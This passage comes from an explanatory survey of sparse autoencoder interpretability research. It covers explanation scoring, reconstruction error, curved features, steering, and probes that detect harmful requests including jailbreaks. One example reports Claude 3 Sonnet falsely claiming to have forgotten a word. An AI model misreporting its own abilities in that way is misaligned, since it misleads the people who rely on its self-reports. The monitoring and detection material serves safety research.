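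Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. It has four steps, which apply equally to latents:

1. Collect texts on which the latent fires, with its activity at each token.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
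3. Give only the description and some new text to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the latent's activity at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activities.

Suppose a latent fires at the end of "can't stop" and "don't stop", and the explainer describes it that way. With each word treated as one token, the simulator might do this:

| | We | can't | stop | laughing | now |
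|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity $a$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted activity $s$ | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum(a-2)(s-2)}{\sqrt{\sum(a-2)^2\,\sum(s-2)^2}}=\frac{44}{\sqrt{48\times48}}=0.92$$

A wrong description such as "negative words" might lead to the prediction (0, 8, 2, 0, 0), which has a correlation of −0.08.

The score also depends on which texts the simulator gets. Bills and colleagues mixed random texts with those that produced the strongest activity. Bricken and colleagues objected that for a sparse latent this mainly tests whether the simulator can tell strong activity from none. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew half their examples from across the latent's whole range of activity, using 60 excerpts of nine tokens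 for each latent. Claude wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, which were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron should make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is extra evidence because an SAE's training includes no information about the next token.

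### Latents against neurons in larger models

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues first inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then repeated the simulation test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and simulator. The latents again scored significantly higher on average. Because the samples were random, these results are better evidence about the typical latent than the Golden Gate Bridge example is.

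In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found the same for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Larger dictionaries also scored higher than smaller ones. Sparsity alone does not explain why latents scored higher than neurons. Each latent fires rarely, while neurons are active on much more text, so the researchers also tested neurons by counting only the few most active ones on each token. This made the neurons easier to describe, but they still scored much lower than latents.

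The finding that latents are easier to interpret than neurons has therefore held up from a one-layer model to a commercial one, with different models doing the scoring.

### Scoring specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

By 2024, language models had become good enough to judge directly whether a text fits a description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate individual activations on a scale from 0 to 3:

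| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Clearly identifies the activating words |

The Golden Gate Bridge latent scored well on this scale. The researchers also applied the scale to latents for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, whose strong activations scored well too. All four latents scored lower where their activity was weak, as in the one-layer model. The transport infrastructure latent, for example, was weakly active on instructions about which holes to pass a part through.

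Templeton and colleagues considered several explanations for why weak activations are less specific. A feature's strength might represent Sonnet's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. Other features might interfere, the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong. They were not very worried, because strong activations affect the output most. Setting weak activations to zero can also improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

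The researchers chose the four latents for their straightforward interpretations. Randomly chosen latents, rated on the same scale, were also significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

They had no comparable measure of sensitivity, which would require an unbiased supply of text about the concept, and such text is hard to generate. A latent might also represent something narrower than its description, and would then fail to fire on much of the text that fits the description.

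### Descriptions that are too broad

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI criticised simulation scores for the same gap. Their terms are precision and recall, and they apply them to the description instead of the latent. Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a sample and the latent fires on the 10 cases that follow "can't" or "don't". The description "the word stop" has these scores:

| Question | Result | OpenAI's term | Anthropic's term |
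|---|---|---|---|
| When the latent fires, does the description fit? | 10 of 10 | Recall | Specificity |
| When the description fits, does the latent fire? | 10 of 100 | Precision | Sensitivity |

Gao and colleagues take the "stop" example from the study by Bills and colleagues, where the overly broad description received a high score. The five-token calculation shows how this can happen. A simulator given the description "the word stop" might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activity, higher than the 0.92 for the more accurate description.

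The order reverses if the test also includes "We stop for lunch now", on which the latent does not fire. Over all ten tokens, the broad description drops to 0.62 and the accurate one stays at 0.93. But few random texts contain "stop", so the usual test would seldom include such a sentence. Anthropic's 0–3 scale has the same weakness, since it rates only text on which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents fire less often and are more specific.

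### Neuron to Graph

Measuring a latent's precision by simulation requires predicting its activity on large amounts of text where it is inactive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

Gao and colleagues therefore turned to Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that Foote and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Its explanations are patterns of tokens, not English sentences, and an ordinary program can match them against text very cheaply. OpenAI's version works as follows:

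1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the latent fires.
2. Cut each text from the front until only the shortest ending remains that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace tokens in this ending with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
4. Add a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on the position in the text.
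5. Measure recall on another 16 activations, and precision on text that matches the pattern.

For the "can't stop" latent, this should give the patterns "can't stop" and "don't stop", because the latent does not fire without the first word.

N2G's results vary widely between latents. In two examples that Gao and colleagues show, one pattern has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other has 0.06 and 0.05. N2G can express only very simple patterns, so a meaningful latent can still score low. For example, N2G would fail on a latent for sadness that fires on many different wordings.

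Gao and colleagues used N2G to compare TopK dictionaries with ReLU dictionaries of the same size and similar L0. On GPT-2 Small, the patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and over 0.9 times the precision of those for ReLU latents. They take this as evidence that TopK reduces spurious activations by setting weak values to zero.

In general, dictionaries with many latents and few active at once were the easiest to describe. A dictionary with 2,048 latents and 512 active at once also scored well, but for the trivial reason that many of its latents fire so often that almost any pattern fits.

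N2G needs little enough compute to test how much of a model the explanations cover together. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's activity with the value its pattern predicted, then ran the rest of GPT-2 Small. The patterns explained more of the model's predictions than pairs of neighbouring tokens would, and patterns from larger and sparser dictionaries explained the most.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is more cautious about GPT-4. It reports that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic", and suggests that better methods, more latents and longer training might help. This fits the Sonnet results, where strong activations matched a single concept and weak ones did so less reliably, because a random sample includes the weak activations that a list of top examples leaves out.

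### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues made scoring cheaper by replacing numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. They argue that little is lost, because a latent is silent on nearly all text and most of the variation lies in whether it fires at all. Two of their methods have become common:

- In detection, a model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage.
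- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fires.

A description that identifies the right word but not the right context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, so the researchers recommend using both. They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each:

| Method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
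|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Predicting all tokens at once requires probabilities that the providers of the best closed models do not offer. At these prices, scoring all 11.7 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $69,000 by detection with Llama, or about $26 million by simulating one token at a time with Claude.

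Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with human judgement about as well. People rated 81 descriptions, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer, scored hardly better than Llama's, although the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama. Both models' descriptions scored about the same as those a person wrote.

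The choice of examples mattered more. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at excluding text that does not activate the latent, but they missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too vague. A test that uses only the strongest activations would not show this difference.

Detection includes passages on which the latent does not fire, so in principle it measures precision too. But Paulo and colleagues used 100 such passages of 32 tokens, or 3,200 tokens. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, most sets of this size would not contain it, and the description "the word stop" would still not be penalized. They acknowledge the need for better ways to choose these passages. One option is to search for text that fits the description and check whether the latent fires on it.

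### Describing latents by their effects

Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that promotes words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple property in common, and its description had a detection score of only 0.6.

They scored such latents by intervention. The model continues a prompt once normally, giving text $g$, and once with the latent artificially strengthened, giving text $i$. A scorer model then estimates how likely the description $z$ is in the light of each text. The score is the average of

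$$\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g)$$

For instance, if the description's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe, so the researchers compared interventions that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount.

Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, and many latents that had low fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. A count of interpretable latents based only on the texts that activate them is therefore probably too low.

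### How stable the scores are

Before comparing scores from different studies, one needs to know how much they depend on the details of the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on about 250 latents each from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, with Google's Gemini Flash doing the scoring. They changed one part of the test at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation:

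$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the test changes. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The results for Pythia were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
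|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A latent's score may reasonably change with the text collection, because a latent for code should do worse on Wikipedia. A new random sample from the same collection should make little difference, but it reordered the scores almost completely. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

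Average scores were steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The comparison with neurons is therefore fairly reliable, because it uses averages from a single procedure. Picking out individual latents by one score is unreliable, as is comparing SAE designs across papers. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

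Some of the ICC values may be low because the latents differ little in interpretability, which lowers the ICC even if the noise is modest. The low reliability reported for fuzzing is also hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, which scores that were mostly noise could not reach. Fuzzing's reliability probably depends on the models and prompts used.

### Latents from random networks

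Even a stable, high score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned if the latents of an untrained network score as well as those of a trained one.

Bricken and colleagues tried this control in 2023 by shuffling the entries in each of their transformer's weight matrices and training a new dictionary on the result. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

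In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the control with automated scores on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the normal models and on several versions with random weights, then scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. As a further control, they fed the normal models random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

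In the 6.9B model, latents from the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, and only the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, as in the one-layer model. The reassuring result of the one-layer control therefore did not carry over to larger models, at least for automated scores.

A latent that fires only on "file" is very easy to describe, and a random network can produce such latents because it still receives a consistent vector for each token. Random weights also need not destroy sparse structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

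$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

which has the same sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ and merely new directions. In toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to make some data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They did find a measure that separates the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

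$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among four tokens has $\ln 4$, or 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more. Their result also does not cast doubt on the best-tested latents in Sonnet, because there is no reason to expect a random network to produce similar activations for a Korean sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it.

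### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the dictionary random instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini then used each latent's description to sort 100 passages by whether they activated the latent. It was right 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

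This is less damaging than it sounds, because the test concerns only when a latent fires. That depends mainly on the encoder, which was trained without restriction. The limit on the decoder was also loose. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

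Freezing the encoder's directions at random values is a harsher test, because random weights then largely determine which texts activate each latent. Only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs. For automated scores, the criticism applies most clearly to the decoder, because a dictionary can score well even when its decoder directions have stayed close to random ones.

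## What the reconstruction leaves out

Automated scores measure only a dictionary's latents. They don't cover the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which can be large. If that part contains features the model relies on, an explanation based only on latents will be incomplete.

### Three measures of fidelity

Variance explained compares the reconstruction with a crude guess, which is to predict the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for every token:

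$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the crude guess scores 0. The measure weights errors equally in all directions, although the model may depend heavily on a direction in which its activations vary little.

Loss recovered measures the harm to the model's predictions. Researchers run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. They compare the resulting loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, with the normal loss, $L_{\text{normal}}$, and with the loss when they set the activation to zero, $L_{\text{zero}}$:

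$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{normal}}}$$

OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but Gao and colleagues give little weight to the figure. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the earlier layers computed, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison.

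"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" favors measuring a reconstruction by the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. When the reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

A reconstruction can recover 98.2% of the loss and still only match a model trained with 10% of the compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's normal loss is 2 and that zeroing the activation raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 2.6%, the rise from 2 to 2.18 is equivalent to losing about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten in compute. The loss is an average over all text, so we can't use the 10% figure to determine which of GPT-4's abilities suffer most.

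| Dictionary | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 4,096 latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the MLP | 79% |
| One-layer model, 131,072 latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the MLP | 94.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all three sizes | Variance explained, with fewer than 300 latents active per token | At least 65% |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the residual stream | 98.2% |
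| GPT-4, 16 million latents | Equivalent training compute | 10% |

These results can't be used to rank the dictionaries, because zeroing the MLP in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model did much less damage than zeroing GPT-4's residual stream. In the one-layer model, the attention layer's output and the token embeddings still reached the output. If zeroing the MLP raised the loss by 0.5, for example, the 21% that the dictionary failed to recover would add only 0.105. That is less than the 0.18 in the GPT-4 example, even though the one-layer model's dictionary has the lower score.

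Sonnet's figure can't be converted into loss recovered. The closest OpenAI equivalent is a scaling-law prediction that 17 million latents, with 32 active per token, would explain about 70% of the variance in GPT-4's activations. But the two laboratories used different layers and numbers of active latents, and they scaled the activations differently. Gao and colleagues gave every activation the same length before measuring the error, so all tokens count equally, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one shared factor, so tokens with long activations count more. OpenAI also used texts of only 64 tokens, and Google DeepMind found that tokens near the start of a text are easier to reconstruct.

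Even within one model, reconstruction error imperfectly predicts the loss. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary's size, the two followed a clean power law. But at the same error, TopK dictionaries harmed GPT-2 Small's predictions less than dictionaries trained by other methods did.

### Why some error might remain

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but OpenAI's measurements fitted its scaling law much better when the law included an irreducible error, a minimum that extra latents do not reduce. Gao and colleagues write that it was "initially not clear" to them why there should be one. Researchers have considered several sources for the missing part:

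- The dictionary may lack latents for rare features. This part of the error should shrink as the dictionary grows, so it cannot explain a permanent minimum.
- The encoder may choose the wrong latents or the wrong activities, even if the dictionary contains the right directions.
- The activations may contain unstructured noise. Extra latents reduce the error on noise so slowly that it would look like a minimum, and Gao and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.
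- Some features may not be single directions, in which case latents can only approximate them.

The limit on active latents probably contributes to the reconstruction error too. OpenAI's minimum error falls when more latents are allowed to be active, as one would expect if many tokens involve more features than the dictionary can use at once.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to distinguish these sources. "Dark matter" is their name for the variation in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B:

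1. Collect about 247,000 activations $\mathbf{x}$, and calculate the SAE's error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for each.
2. On 150,000 of them, find the matrix $B$ for which $B\mathbf{x}$ best predicts $\mathbf{e}$.
3. On the rest, treat $B\mathbf{x}$ as the linear error and $\mathbf{e}-B\mathbf{x}$ as the nonlinear error.

Missing features should appear mainly in the linear error. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error on $(2,\,1)$ is $(0,\,1)$, and a matrix that copies the second coordinate predicts the error on every token. If the dictionary instead has both latents, but the second fires only above 0.5, the error is 0.4 when the second coordinate is 0.4 and zero when it is 1. No matrix can reproduce this pattern, so some of the error is nonlinear.

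A linear function of the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the reconstruction error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage would explain little of this, because the predicted errors pointed in quite different directions from the activations.

As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant if the number of active latents was fixed. This suggests that new latents represent features that were previously part of the linear error, and that adding more latents will not remove the nonlinear error. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although fewer dictionaries were available there. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear error.

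Larger dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark checked the method on artificial activations with known amounts of noise. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as the true activations, removed some of the latents, and added random noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. The method's estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The check failed when the artificial activations were sums of random vectors, so the method depends on how the features are arranged.

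One way to test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in content is to train a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small, and one would expect a larger gap if the nonlinear error contained no features.

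The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error hurts the language model's performance. Adding either that part or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

The encoder seems to cause little of the error. For each activation, the researchers searched for a better combination of latents, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. That result fits poorly with their suggestion that the nonlinear error is mostly SAE mistakes, since a better choice of latents should correct some of them. The mistakes could instead lie in the decoder directions, or the number of active latents could be too low. Features that are not single directions would also produce nonlinear error.

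### Days arranged in a circle

A feature that needs several dimensions may just be several simpler features together, so it isn't necessarily a problem for dictionaries. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its space splits it into either statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog with one direction each.

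To find candidate multidimensional features, researchers grouped a sparse autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. If Monday is at an angle of zero, day $\alpha$ is at

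$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\;\sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

so Wednesday, with $\alpha=2$, is at $(-0.22,\,0.97)$. The researchers moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The position on the circle is therefore enough to tell the rest of the model which day the prompt mentions. It does not follow that the model adds days by rotating the circle.

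Engels, Michaud and colleagues also thought that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found that the days behave more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days.

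Clock times in the prompt shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between them.

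A dictionary could describe seven separate weekday states with seven latents and lose little except their order. But Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Part of the step-like pattern also came from the model's scores for the weekday words.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Character count, which takes many more values, gives stronger evidence of a curved feature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to count the characters since the last line break. It then has to compare this count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

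The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and calculated Haiku's average early-layer activation for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, not the straight line that a single direction would produce, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variation. A linear formula can still predict the count from the activation with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so accurate linear prediction is not evidence that a feature is one-dimensional.

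A curve is a compromise between separate directions and a single line. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. If all the counts were on one line, neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish unless the activation vectors for high counts were extremely long.

The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let the angle $\theta_i$ represent a count of $i$, and let $\theta_k$ represent a line width of $k$. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\delta$ before comparing them, which gives a score of

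$$\cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\delta)$$

This score is highest when the count is a fixed distance below the width, whatever the width is. With one dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing rather than peaking at a particular distance.

Haiku has heads that use a rotation to align counts with widths. In the first head examined, the rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between counts and widths from about 0.25 to almost 1, with the best match at a count slightly below the width. Several heads with different rotations work together, because a single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

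To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In one prompt, they replaced the part of the activation that represents a count of 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line.

### How latents cover a curve

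Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary of 10 million latents for Haiku captures the character count with ten latents. Each fires over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. For most counts two are active, and their relative strength indicates the position between them. The reconstruction from these ten latents closely follows the curve that represents the count in the model, with slight kinks near each decoder direction.

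How much error such a covering leaves depends on how many latents can be active. Take a circle of radius 1 and $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions. If only one latent may be active, the average squared error is

$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

If only one latent can be active at a time, the error in reconstructing points on a circle is 6.4% of the variance with 7 latents and 1.7% with 14. If two neighbouring latents can be active, they can reconstruct every point exactly. A simple curve like this therefore cannot explain error that remains however many latents are added. A curved feature with many dimensions could in practice, because extra latents would reduce its error so slowly. The dark-matter study did not measure how much of the nonlinear error comes from such features.

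An SAE can also reconstruct a whole curve with a compact group of latents instead of covering it piece by piece. The three latents 120 degrees apart in the earlier hand-worked example can reconstruct every point on a circle, with at most two active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares such compact groups with piecewise coverings. In artificial data with known curves, SAEs found compact groups most reliably when about four latents were active per activation. When fewer were active, unrelated latents shared pieces of each curve, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at once. In language models, SAEs mostly learned an inefficient mixture of the two solutions.

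A dictionary can be hard to read even where its reconstruction is good, a difficulty Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Their description with latents is correct, but it breaks one rotation into many separate interactions. They could not see the pattern just by inspecting the texts that activate each latent, and recognised the latents' roles only after testing them on text with controlled line widths.

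They also found the curve because of the dictionary. Their first attempt, without one, made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. In Mistral, the weekday circle's plane also worked better across layers when it was derived from SAE latents than when it was fitted directly to the activations. When Engels, Michaud and colleagues used the two planes from layer 8 to change the day at layer 6, only the SAE plane had much effect.

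### How much of the linear representation hypothesis survives

The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. The weekday and character-count results contradict only the first. Engels, Michaud and colleagues propose to replace it with

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a short list of numbers for feature $i$, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in a small subspace of the activations. If every list contains one number, this is the original hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues start from the same revised assumption in their model of how SAEs scale.

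The second claim has better support. If on-off features have strengths $s_i$ and directions $\mathbf{w}_i$ at right angles, the squared length of an activation is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. This equals the dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i\mathbf{w}_i$, so the squared length is a linear function of the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear function predicts the squared length of real activations almost perfectly. This result is expected if activations are sums of nearly independent directions, but other structures might also produce it.

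They nevertheless adopt a weaker hypothesis for their own analysis, that only part of an activation is a sparse sum and the rest may be noise or something else. They cite a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, who found features that do not fit into any small subspace. The study used recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks, so it shows that other encodings are possible but not that large language models use them.

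Nobody knows what share of a language model's features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 but found few interpretable examples besides days, months and years. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* shows curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B and calls such structures ubiquitous, but it chose concepts that vary continuously.

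A single direction is still a reasonable first description of a concept that is either present or absent, such as Arabic script. For a quantity such as position in a line, a researcher who examines latents one at a time will find ten detectors with overlapping ranges and may not notice that together they represent a single quantity.

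## Using latents for detection and steering

A dictionary could still be useful even if it leaves out part of the activation or describes one quantity with ten latents. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition should let researchers, among other things, monitor a model for a particular feature and change its behaviour predictably by changing the values of a few features.

Templeton and colleagues gave an example of both detection and steering in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Sonnet answered that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and answered that it could not really forget it. Activating a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The example used a single prompt and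 doesn't show whether another method would have worked as well.

### Directions built from a few examples

Researchers can find a direction for a concept without a dictionary. The simplest method takes $n$ prompts that contain the concept and $n$ that do not, and subtracts the average activations:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i^{-}$$

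Templeton and colleagues compared latents with directions computed from a few examples in seven cases. In most cases, they computed the direction from the one or two examples they had used to find the latent. They tuned the steering strength by hand. Both methods worked about equally well for gender bias and agreement. In the other five cases, which concerned secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latent steered Sonnet usefully. The researchers also could not interpret any of the few-example directions from the texts that most strongly activated them.

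The comparison favours latents, because the researchers chose seven cases in which steering with a latent had already worked. It also gave the alternative very little data. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and everything else about a prompt adds a random vector with an average squared length of 4, at right angles to the concept. The cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and the concept's direction is then roughly

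$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+8/n}}$$

This is 0.33 with one example of each kind and 0.95 with 72. A direction from a single pair of prompts mostly reflects irrelevant differences between them, which would explain why it is hard to interpret and steers badly. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might match or beat latents with more examples.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test with thousands of examples. They wanted to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, even those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected probes based on a few latents to generalise well, because such probes would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

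The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, which included jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Both sets also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

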